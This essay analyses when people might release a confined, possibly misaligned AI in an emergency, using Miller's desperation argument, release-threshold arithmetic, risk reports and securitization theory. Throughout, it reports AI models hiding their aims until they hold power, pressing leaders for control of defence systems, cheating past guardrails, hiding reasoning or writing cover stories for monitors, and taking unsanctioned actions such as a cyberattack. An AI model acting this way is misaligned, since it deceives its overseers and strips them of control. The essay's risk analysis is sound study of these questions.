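# Releasing a Risky AI in Desperate Circumstances: War, Pandemic or a Rival's AI

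## What releasing an AI in an emergency means, and where the idea comes from

AI developers sometimes keep a system under tight limits because they don't understand it well enough to trust it. Releasing it in desperate circumstances means deliberately loosening those limits before the doubts are resolved, because the people in charge expect a disaster if they leave the AI unused. The disaster might be defeat in war, a pandemic, or a more reckless developer switching on its own system. Writers on AI risk have discussed this since at least 2012, at first mainly as one of several ways a plan to contain a dangerous AI could fail.

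Suppose a government laboratory has an AI that plans military operations better than the general staff does. It runs on computers with no outside connection, and a few officers type in questions and read the answers. In testing it has several times got round a rule it should have followed, and nobody on the team can explain why. The country is losing a war and expects its capital to fall within three weeks. The team thinks the AI could probably halt the advance if it controlled the drones and communication networks directly, because officers relaying its advice are too slow. One member estimates a 5% chance that it would then do something terrible and that nobody could stop it, while another estimates 40%. A year earlier, the team would have refused to give the AI that control at either estimate.

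*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that Marine Corps University Press published in 2026, describes a similar fictional war. An American AI presses the country's leaders for access to all defence systems, insisting that nothing else can stop a Chinese AI. In May 2030 the American AI takes total control. The Chinese system responds within twelve hours, and the two destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology. The story isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it adds a complication to the laboratory case. The argument for release may come from the AI itself, and people who cannot check its honesty would be relying on its account of the threat.

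### Confinement, misalignment and loss of control

Confinement, also called containment or "boxing", means limiting what an AI can reach, do or influence because it may be dangerous. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for confining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. Yampolskiy defines the technical problem as restricting such a system to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation.

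Perfect confinement would make an AI useless, since even watching it lets some information out. Practical schemes therefore leave a channel open but are designed to keep it narrow. Yampolskiy suggested asking only questions that a human could in principle answer unaided, such as which of two candidate cancer treatments to investigate first. The survey describes confinement as a reasonable first line of defence that may buy time with less advanced systems. It also reports a near-consensus that external limits would fail against a truly superintelligent AI, and warns that simple precautions may leave a research team feeling safer than it is.

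Confining an AI also has a drawback, because an AI that acts freely can do more for its owners. In peacetime confinement means slower work, but for the laboratory described above it may mean losing the capital city.

Misalignment means that an AI has aims or tendencies that differ from what its developers intended. Developers train a modern AI on large amounts of data, and its dispositions emerge from that training rather than being written in line by line. The economist James Miller, in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, gives the example of an AI that its makers reward for making people happy. Happy people usually smile, so the AI learns to aim for smiles. Later, when it is clever enough to see that humans would object, it hides this aim until it no longer needs their approval. Miller compares the makers to King Lear, who could not tell love from flattery and did not consider that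 a daughter might act differently once she had power over him. The officers in the laboratory face the same difficulty. Months of sound advice from a confined AI are weak evidence of how it would behave if it controlled drones, because a misaligned AI that understood its position would give sound advice too.

There is no dependable remedy yet. A critic of the AI companies, quoted by Fortune (2026), described the state of the art as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

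Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A release can lead to it, but so can ordinary reliance. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a worry about APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors. As trust in it grew, acting on its recommendations might become routine and challenging them difficult. Similarly, a general staff could follow a confined AI's plans so closely, and for so long, that the officers' approval meant little and the AI was running the war without having been released.

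### Degrees of release

Release, then, covers any deliberate loosening of limits, and it comes in degrees.

| Degree of release | What the developer allows | Taking it back |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A few people question the AI and decide for themselves whether to act | Stop asking |
| Wider internal use | Staff across the organisation use it in daily work, perhaps to build further AI | Possible, but the work may have come to depend on it |
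| Selected users | Chosen outsiders get access, sometimes to abilities that others do not | Close the accounts |
| Autonomous action | The AI acts through networks, money or machines without approval for each step | Possible only while people can still notice and stop what it does |
| Public access | Anyone can use it through the developer's service | Shut the service; the effects of past use remain |
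| Published weights | Anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run a copy | Impossible once copies have spread |

The order is rough, since an AI that chats with the public may be less dangerous than a secret one that controls a weapons network. In the war case, the team would probably skip public access and go straight from advice to autonomous action, for a single user. Armed forces have already moved some way towards autonomous action with much simpler machines. Sotala's 2016 blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes missile defences whose operators have a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

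One model can also be at several degrees of release at once. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later the company said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would release the model broadly anyway, limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A model can also be well past the advice-only stage without being released in the everyday sense. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, use a system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, though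 the company has no plans to release it externally.

### Miller's argument

The idea that desperation could lead someone to free a dangerous AI goes back to Miller's book *Singularity Rising* (2012). Sotala and Yampolskiy paraphrase Miller as saying that a person close to death, whether from natural causes, losing a war or any other reason, might free even a potentially dangerous AGI. This would be rational if the person cared primarily about their own survival and thought that even a small chance of rescue by the AI was better than near-certain death.

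"Rational" here means only that the choice serves the chooser's own ends. Deaths the AI might cause among other people don't count, so the argument shows why a dying person might release it but not whether they would be justified. The requirement of certain death is also stricter than it looks. Defeat in war means certain death for some leaders and soldiers, but usually not for most citizens, so releasing the same AI can be a very different gamble for a ruler than for the population.

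Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument is a prediction about people, not advice. It appears in a passage on why the owners of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, would be tempted to turn it into a system that acts. The passage also describes more ordinary pressures, such as the speed of financial trading and of weapons. Confinement depends on people being willing to maintain it, and some of them may one day have strong reasons to stop.

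In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Miller applied related reasoning to investors. He said you should be willing to bet everything you own that a huge asteroid will miss the Earth, because if you lose, nobody will be left to pay. An investor in a company that might either get rich or destroy the world is in a similar position. Muehlhauser objected that nobody can influence the asteroid, whereas investors can refuse their money and urge others to do the same. Miller replied with the example of a mine that holds a precious metal and perhaps a monster able to destroy civilisation. If you refuse to fund the dig, somebody else will, and if this company fails, another will eventually work the mine. A self-interested investor therefore ignores the total probability of disaster and considers how much their own money changes it, which is hardly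 at all.

The dying person and the investor both subtract the harm they expect to suffer anyway, but the dying person has firmer grounds for doing so, having medical evidence that death is coming. The investor relies on a forecast of what other people will do, and if enough investors believe the forecast, they help make it true.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, objected that, apart from a chapter on emulated human brains, the book considers only a single "ultra AI" that rises from human level to vast superiority in weeks, days or even hours. Hanson found this timescale unsupported and expected instead an industry of many firms, each adding a small part. Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that the analysis of investors is worthless to anyone who considers such an intelligence explosion unlikely enough.

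Hanson's objection weakens the version of the argument from desperation in which a single AI decides the fate of the world. If no AI is ever far ahead of the rest of the world, freeing one is less likely to save a losing country and also less likely to ruin everybody else. But a more modest version remains, because the argument does not need an AI that is superior at everything. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala argues that a few "crucial capabilities" would be enough for catastrophe, and names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. These are roughly the abilities that a losing side would want. An AI strong in one of them could look to its owners like a way to save themselves and still cause ten million deaths, the post's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

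Miller's situation later came closer to that of the person in the argument. At 57 he had a stroke, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in the brain, and he lives with constant pain and a risk of another stroke of a few percent a year. He writes that he opposes AI progress but needs it to recover. He has leaned towards declining radiation treatment, partly because advanced AI may soon either kill everyone or make safer treatment possible. Yet he still thinks that building a much smarter AI before solving alignment would probably lead to extinction. Neither of the argument's original conditions quite holds for him, because his death is not near-certain and he evidently cares about more than his own survival.

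The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), extends the patient's reasoning to everyone now alive, comparing the launch of superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, argue that now and never are not the only choices, since people could also take the time to do the job properly. This is a strong argument against hurrying in general, but it helps the laboratory less, because an enemy army leaves it only three weeks to decide.

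### Other reasons for letting an AI out

Desperation was one of four reasons for voluntary release in Sotala's post of 2016. The 2018 version had five:

- Economic benefit or competitive pressure. A company whose rivals let AI run their operations may have to do the same or lose. The danger of large losses does not always deter firms: in 2012 a software fault cost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million.
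- Criminal or terrorist purposes, the reason that Sotala added in 2018.
- Ethical or philosophical conviction. A designer may come to see the AI as something like a child, or think that it has a right to act for itself.
- Confidence in the AI's safety. The developers may think it too weak to do harm, or believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have given it human values.
- Desperate circumstances, such as being otherwise close to death.

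The larger purpose of the list was to show that confinement can fail even when the engineering works perfectly. A careful group's efforts to confine its AI are of limited use once another group releases a similar one for any of these reasons.

Desperate decision-makers may accept that an AI is dangerous, want none of the harm it could do, and release it anyway. They differ from terrorists, who may welcome the danger, and from a confident team, which may have misjudged the risk and could change its mind given better evidence. If another test showed that the AI is misaligned, a desperate team might raise its estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% and still release the AI, because the alternative looks worse. Evidence about the threat, or about another way to meet it, is more likely to change the outcome.

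Releasing an AI under competitive pressure is the most similar case, since a firm can also know the risk and go ahead. The difference is that the firm normally expects to lose only business if it holds back. That difference shrinks when developers believe a rival's success would be a disaster for everyone. The critic quoted by Fortune said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that fear is already a mild form of desperation.

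### What developers are holding back in 2026

When Miller wrote, no laboratory had an AI worth confining. In 2016 Sotala wrote that researchers used no confinement safeguards and reasonably saw no need for them. That had changed by 24 November 2026, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside and around the two companies. According to these people, both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

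The report gives two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, also makes it better at cheating, including by getting past safety guardrails when that earns a higher score. Second, researchers have long read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a "cover story" for the people who monitor them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

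The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter, so it is hard to tell how many people "many" refers to. Still, events support part of their account. Fortune reported that models in internal testing at both companies had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Both companies also conceded much in their replies to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

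Staff and outside researchers are debating whether companies should permanently keep future frontier models internal and give outsiders some of the benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The policy would also leave the most capable and least trusted systems running in a few known places, where a government that expected to lose a war could ask for them.

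## Weighing the danger of the AI against the danger of the threat

A government that asked for such a system would have to compare the danger it already faces with the one it would create. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) introduces this comparison with a game of Russian roulette. Most people would refuse to take a one-in-six risk of dying for a million dollars. Someone who is broke and has an illness they can't afford to treat might accept, because they have less to lose and the money could buy them years of life.

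Baum then puts human civilisation in the player's place. A "great downside dilemma" is a choice about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded, and could end civilisation if it failed. Baum's earliest case is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The test went ahead because they thought the chance exceptionally small, though they conceded in their report "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Germany had already surrendered and Japan was close to defeat, although Baum describes the circumstances as desperate. The physicists seem to have accepted the risk because they thought it tiny, so the case is a weak precedent for releasing an AI when its makers put the chance of disaster at 5% or 40%.

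Baum offers a harder example involving artificial general intelligence. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else, such as nuclear war. Baum thinks that either launching the AI or suffering through without it might be right, depending on the details. Simple algebra shows which details matter most.

### The release threshold

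Let *p* be the chance that the threat ends in disaster if the AI stays confined. Let *h* be the share of that risk the AI would remove if released, so *h* = 0.5 means it halves the risk. Let *r* be the chance that the release itself ends in disaster. Assume for now that the two disasters are equally bad, that suffering both is no worse than suffering one, and that neither makes the other more or less likely.

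If the AI stays confined, the chance of escaping disaster is 1 − *p*. If the team releases it, two things have to go well. The AI must not cause a disaster, which has probability 1 − *r*, and the reduced threat must not cause one either, which has probability 1 − *p* + *ph*. Release is the better choice when

(1 − *r*)(1 − *p* + *ph*) > 1 − *p*

which rearranges to

*r* < *ph* / (1 − *p* + *ph*).

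The right-hand side is the release threshold, the highest estimated risk from the AI at which the decision-makers would still release it.

| Chance of disaster without the AI (*p*) | Threshold if the AI removes half the risk (*h* = 0.5) | Threshold if it removes a tenth (*h* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 43% | 13% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

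The table illustrates Miller's argument with numbers. In quiet times, when *p* is 2%, a team should refuse to release an AI that has more than a 1% chance of causing disaster. When *p* reaches 95%, the team should accept almost any AI that halves the danger, even though the AI is no safer. In the last row the size of *h* no longer matters, because people who are certain to die without the AI lose nothing by releasing it.

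Miller's claim that even a small chance of rescue is enough to justify releasing the AI holds only when death is very close to certain. Suppose the AI offers a 1% chance of rescue. Someone with a 99% chance of dying should then accept a risk from the AI of up to about 50%, but someone with a 95% chance of dying should accept only 16%.

In the laboratory from the previous section, one member of the team put the AI's risk at 5% and another at 40%. If the AI would halve the danger from the war, they disagree about release only while *p* is between about 10% and 57%. Both refuse below that range, as the team did a year earlier, and both favor release above it. The war has now worsened enough that they agree to release the AI, although they have learned nothing new about it and their estimates of its risk still differ by a factor of eight.

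Baum's example assumes that a successful AI would remove all the other threats to humanity, so *h* is 1 and the threshold is 60%. An AI that poses a 50% risk passes the test, but it would fail if it removed less than two-thirds of the other risks. Baum also suggests reducing the danger from AI by keeping humanity out of desperate circumstances, for instance by cutting greenhouse gas emissions or improving conditions for the world's poor. These measures would lower *p*. If better government cut *p* from 60% to 30%, the AI would fail the test even if it could remove every other threat.

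### How much the AI would really help

The table also shows how much the acceptable risk depends on *h*. At *p* = 30%, a team that expects the AI to halve the danger should accept a risk of 18%. If the AI would really remove only a tenth of the danger, the team should accept only 4%. A team could easily overestimate *h*, since it would judge the AI by what it does well. For example, an AI that plans better than the general staff may still be unable to stop an army that has far more ammunition.

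The team also has to compare release with its best alternative, which may be much better than doing nothing. Suppose that negotiation would cut the danger from 30% to 15%, and that the AI would halve the remaining danger. The threshold for release is then 8% instead of 18%. A confined AI may also be one of the alternatives. If giving the AI full control of the drones would cut the danger from 30% to 15%, but advice relayed by officers would already cut it to 18%, handing over control gains only three percentage points. Assuming that the advice is safe, the threshold for going further is about 3.5%. In the story the team thinks the officers are too slow, and the case for release depends heavily on whether that is true.

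Independence is another doubtful assumption. Baum gives an example from stratospheric geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles high into the atmosphere. The particles drop out within about five to ten years, so they would need constant replacement. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while the survivors were still coping with the first disaster. An AI released in wartime might carry a similar risk, because bombing could kill the operators or cut the lines they would need to shut it down, in which case a value of *r* measured in peacetime would be too low.

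The estimates can also be wrong together. If the AI itself makes the case for release, as in the fictional war with China, a misaligned AI could exaggerate both *p* and *h* and understate *r*, and all three errors would favour release. To use the formula safely, a team would need figures for the threat from people or instruments that the AI could not influence.

### Whose deaths count

The assumption that the two disasters are equally bad matters even more. Suppose that the threat would kill 80 million people and an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion. With *p* at 30%, keeping the AI confined means 24 million expected deaths. Releasing it halves that to 12 million but adds *r* times 8 billion. Release therefore saves lives on average only if *r* is below about 0.15%, less than a hundredth of 18%.

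A more desperate situation barely changes this result. Even if defeat were certain and the AI were certain to prevent it, the threshold would be only 1%, since 80 million is a hundredth of 8 billion. The more optimistic member of the laboratory team, whose estimate is 5%, should therefore refuse however badly the war is going.

The 80 million die in either disaster. A government that counted only its own citizens would regard the two outcomes as equally bad and go back to a threshold of 18%, or to 90% when defeat was nearly certain. The entire drop from 18% to 0.15% comes from counting the other 7.92 billion people. Two officials who agreed on every fact about the AI and the war could still disagree about release if only one of them counted those people.

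Consent is a further problem. The player in Baum's game risks their own life, but a government that releases a dangerous AI risks everyone's. At a risk of exactly 0.15%, release would save an expected 12 million lives in the threatened country and lose an expected 12 million, 99% of them in other countries. People in a neutral country would bear the risk and gain nothing, so for them both *p* and the threshold are zero. A laboratory working in secret could hardly ask for their consent.

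Demanding everybody's agreement would be too strict, since governments impose small risks on foreigners all the time, for example by running nuclear power stations near a border. But most people think that killing a stranger to save a fellow citizen is worse than failing to save the citizen, even though one person dies either way. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than 0.15%.

Stakes also differ within a country. A ruler who expects to be executed after a defeat might have a *p* of 95% and a threshold of 90%. A citizen who would probably survive an occupation might have a *p* of 2% and a threshold of 1%. If the AI's risk were 10%, the ruler, who makes the decision, would gain by releasing it, while the citizen would lose. Miller's *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* describes a similar conflict that could arise without a war. Older political leaders might benefit if a superintelligence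 could extend their lives, and so could push for its rapid development despite a substantial risk of human extinction. Miller cautiously puts humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence at 10% to 40%, which implies an AI risk of 60% to 90%. At that risk, releasing an AI that halved the danger from the threat would make sense only for people whose own chance of disaster was already above about 75% to 95%.

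A released AI might also do something terrible without killing everyone, so a single figure for *r* hides a range of outcomes. Suppose one team member's 5% consists of a 4.5% chance of another 80 million deaths and a 0.5% chance of extinction. With *p* at 30%, release would mean about 55 million expected deaths, compared with 24 million if the AI stayed confined. The chance of extinction accounts for 40 million of the 55 million, so it would be more useful for the team to debate that 0.5% than the other 4.5%.

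Some outcomes may be worse than death. Miller has had one stroke, and fears dying less than being left conscious, immobile and in constant pain by another. Miller believes that advanced AI carries a similar risk. This weakens Miller's argument, in which someone certain to die has nothing to lose. A dying person who thinks a misaligned AI might cause prolonged suffering does have something to lose, so they should no longer accept every value of *r*.

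Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure for extinction. Baum asks whether humanity should be indifferent to an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population at the same quality of life. The AI wouldn't change the expected population, yet many people would refuse the gamble without hesitation. They must think that losing everyone is worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, perhaps because it also rules out all future generations. For them, the threshold in the war case is below 0.15%.

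Baum goes further on geoengineering. If civilisation could survive the worst of ordinary global warming but would collapse if geoengineering suddenly stopped, then it may be best to abstain, no matter how painful the warming or how unlikely the stoppage. Taken literally, this would rule out any gamble with extinction to prevent a survivable disaster, including the atomic test of 1945. That seems too strong, since nearly every large project carries some tiny chance of ending the world. But the distinction between survivable disasters and extinction is sound, because countries have recovered from losing wars and none could recover from extinction.

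### The value of waiting

A team can often wait, rather than choose between releasing the AI now and never releasing it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) examines waiting for the world as a whole, using the distinction between state risks and step risks from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting adds state risk, but it can reduce the step risk if researchers use the time to make the AI safer. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the AI's risk falls by more each year than the other risks rise.

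McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. The philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural existential risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. If asteroids, volcanoes and the like were the only other danger, a year's delay would do roughly ten thousand times more good than harm. Threats that people create, such as engineered pathogens, are much larger and could reverse the result. (Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence makes a related calculation for people who would otherwise die of old age.)

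McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and they describe a whole field of research over decades. At one percentage point a year, the laboratory's three weeks would reduce *r* by only about 0.06 points. Work on a single system could achieve more, because its makers might find and repair a particular fault. Suppose that *p* is 30%, *h* is 0.5 and *r* is 10%. Releasing the AI immediately gives a total risk of disaster of 23.5%. If a month of repairs would cut *r* to 5%, the total after the month is about 19%. Waiting is then better if it adds less than about 5 percentage points to the chance that disaster strikes before the AI can help. In general, waiting is better roughly when further testing cuts *r* by more than the threat grows in the meantime.

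Testing can help even when it doesn't lead to any repairs. Suppose the team thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the AI is misaligned and would certainly cause a disaster, and a four-in-five chance that it is harmless. Because *r* is 20% and the threshold is 18%, the team doesn't release the AI and faces a 30% risk from the threat. With a perfect test, the team could release the AI only if it was harmless, which would reduce the total risk to 18%. It would be worth accepting nearly 15% additional danger to get such a test.

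Real tests are less reliable. If a misaligned AI could pass half the time, perhaps because it realised it was being tested, the total risk would fall only to 25%, and the test would justify accepting up to about 7% of additional danger. If a misaligned AI could always pass, waiting for the result would be pointless.

Testing helps a team much less when it is close to despair. With *p* at 95% and the same AI, immediate release gives a 58% chance of disaster. A perfect test lowers that only to 57%, because if it shows the AI is misaligned, the team keeps the AI confined and is almost certainly ruined anyway. On these assumptions, a desperate team isn't careless to skip the safety tests.

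But this again assumes that the two disasters are equally bad. If the threat would kill 80 million people and the AI would kill everyone, releasing the system untested means about 1.6 billion expected deaths, compared with about 46 million if the perfect test is used first. The test is therefore extremely valuable to everyone except the losing country's rulers, for whom it is almost useless.

### Whether anyone can estimate the AI's risk

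All these calculations depend on the value of *r*. McAleese collected several estimates of the chance that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. Two surveys of experts produced estimates of 18% and 5%, while Ord gave 10% for this century, assuming serious efforts at prevention. With McAleese's own 50% and Miller's 60% to 90%, the estimates range from 5% to 90%, partly because they don't all refer to the same event. McAleese argues that an estimate only needs to be within the right order of magnitude, because existential risks differ from each other by several orders. That is reasonable for comparing AI with asteroids, but it doesn't help a team decide whether *r* is above or below 18%.

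A team would want an estimate for its own system. The most detailed public attempt is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's models up to July 2026, including the unreleased Model 2. It gives its conclusions in words. Unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", and models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. Much of the argument depends on this second claim, because staff having seen no severe misalignment is good evidence only if a model could not have hidden it. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous tendencies appear suddenly as models grow.

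Anthropic rated the overall risk of misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic also had to raise an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company had therefore underestimated that risk during those months without knowing it.

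"Low" is also hard to use in the formula. It could mean 3%, which would be acceptable to a team with a threshold of 18% but twenty times the limit for a team with a threshold of 0.15%.

METR, a group that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public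 evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing matters a great deal in an emergency. An AI that is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe will often be too weak to prevent one. Once it is strong enough to change the outcome of a war, *h* goes up and the best available argument for a low *r* no longer holds. The two abilities aren't identical, and an AI might be excellent at designing vaccines but unable to escape from its operators. The overlap is much greater for war, since breaking into networks and directing weapons would help both a losing army and an AI trying to resist being shut down.

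More access to the company's data did not remove the uncertainty. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. This time Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot easily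 check the judgement. If several developers each had to decide whether to release an AI, they would be working from different and largely secret evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control is a deeper problem than secrecy. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly produce one able to topple a state. Cotra proposes gathering far more concrete evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that scientists outside the companies can form their own view.

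The evidence a team needs depends on its threshold. If the disasters are equally bad and *p* is 95%, the team only has to believe that *r* is below 90%, and rough judgement is enough. If the AI could kill everyone and the threshold is 0.15%, the team needs something close to proof. By a standard statistical rule, the team would need about 2,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.15%. The trials would also have to be realistic enough that the AI behaved as it would in the real situation, and no team could run 2,000 such trials of giving an AI control of a war.

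Ordinary use provides some of the missing evidence for models that are already public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without serious incident. A confined AI has no such record. Its makers could build part of one by releasing it in small, reversible steps, but they would have to start well before the emergency.

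## How calling a situation an emergency lowers the standard of proof

An emergency can justify accepting more risk from an AI, because the maximum acceptable risk rises as the threat grows, but it doesn't justify trusting a weaker estimate of how risky the AI is. People under threat often relax both standards at once, and the lower standard of proof is easy to miss because it concerns who bears the burden of proof.

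Suppose the threshold is 18%, and two team members still put the AI's risk at 5% and 40%. In peacetime, anyone who wants to release the AI has to show that its risk is below 18%. They can't, because a competent colleague says 40%, so the AI stays confined. In the war, the team has the same evidence, but the commander decides that anyone who objects has to show that the risk is above 18%. They can't, because another colleague says 5%, so the officers hand the drones over to the AI.

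### How a threat suspends the ordinary rules

*Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) observes that governments have often bent their own constitutions in the name of an urgent threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how this happens in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) and called the process securitization. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, it starts when someone in authority declares that a thing with a legitimate claim to survive, such as a state, faces an immediate threat to its existence. The issue had belonged to ordinary politics, with public debate and the usual government procedures, but now those procedures look like obstacles because the country might not survive long enough to complete them. If the relevant audience agrees, the speaker can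 claim the right to use "whatever means are necessary".

Under a rule that developers must test an AI before releasing it, an officer who wants to skip the test normally needs a reason. Once an emergency is declared, the officer who wants to run the test needs one instead, and "we don't know whether it's safe" sounds weak when an army is approaching.

Leaders can act on a claim of emergency without convincing the public. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of research on securitization theory, cites a study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public, but Parliament's agreement was enough. A secret laboratory might need to convince only one minister and two generals, who would hear far fewer objections than a parliament does.

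The theory is hard to test because, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, its founders were vague about what counts as acceptance. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, argues that the theory explains how AI became a security issue but offers little insight into what different governments then do about it. The theory also can't distinguish a real threat from an imaginary one. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorism, yet governments have suspended civil rights over terrorism and not over traffic accidents. So the size of a danger doesn't determine how people respond to it. The army outside the capital may still be a real threat, and some critics want governments to treat climate change as an emergency because they think it is one.

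### Threats and risks in writing about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this process in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They distinguish describing a threat, with a named adversary and little time left, which justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, from describing a risk, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, which justifies precautions and safety margins. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mostly described a threat. Its report mentioned China 696 times, and about 11% of the themes the researchers marked in it concerned militarisation, against 3% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 2% of the themes concerned militarisation and 20% concerned regulation.

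The researchers chose the texts themselves and counted themes, so their figures show how officials write but can't show that anybody skipped a safety test as a result. Still, the distinction between a threat and a risk fits the laboratory well. The war is easy to describe as a threat because it has an enemy and a date. The AI's possible misalignment has neither, so it sounds like a risk. A minister who hears both descriptions in one briefing may decide to act on the war and refer the AI to a working group, even if the AI could kill a hundred times as many people.

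Some people describe AI itself as the emergency. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify its statement as threat language used on behalf of all humanity. They also report a possible reason why such appeals tend to lose to national ones. A nation has a clearly defined opponent, which strengthens its members' sense of identity, and humanity has none. If that is right, officials in a war will tend to count mainly their own citizens. In the earlier example, that alone raised the threshold from 0.15% to 18%.

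*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that abstract threats meet little resistance because nobody has direct experience that contradicts them. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured finding. The effect would matter most for a rival's secret AI, which almost none of the people making the decision would have seen, and least for an army whose tanks the general staff can count.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

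Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China has already lowered the standards for military AI. They contrast these standards with those of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, yet still proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a far lower target for designers. He also thought that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations now do both, citing the race and "speculative" existential risks to justify the levels of risk they prefer.

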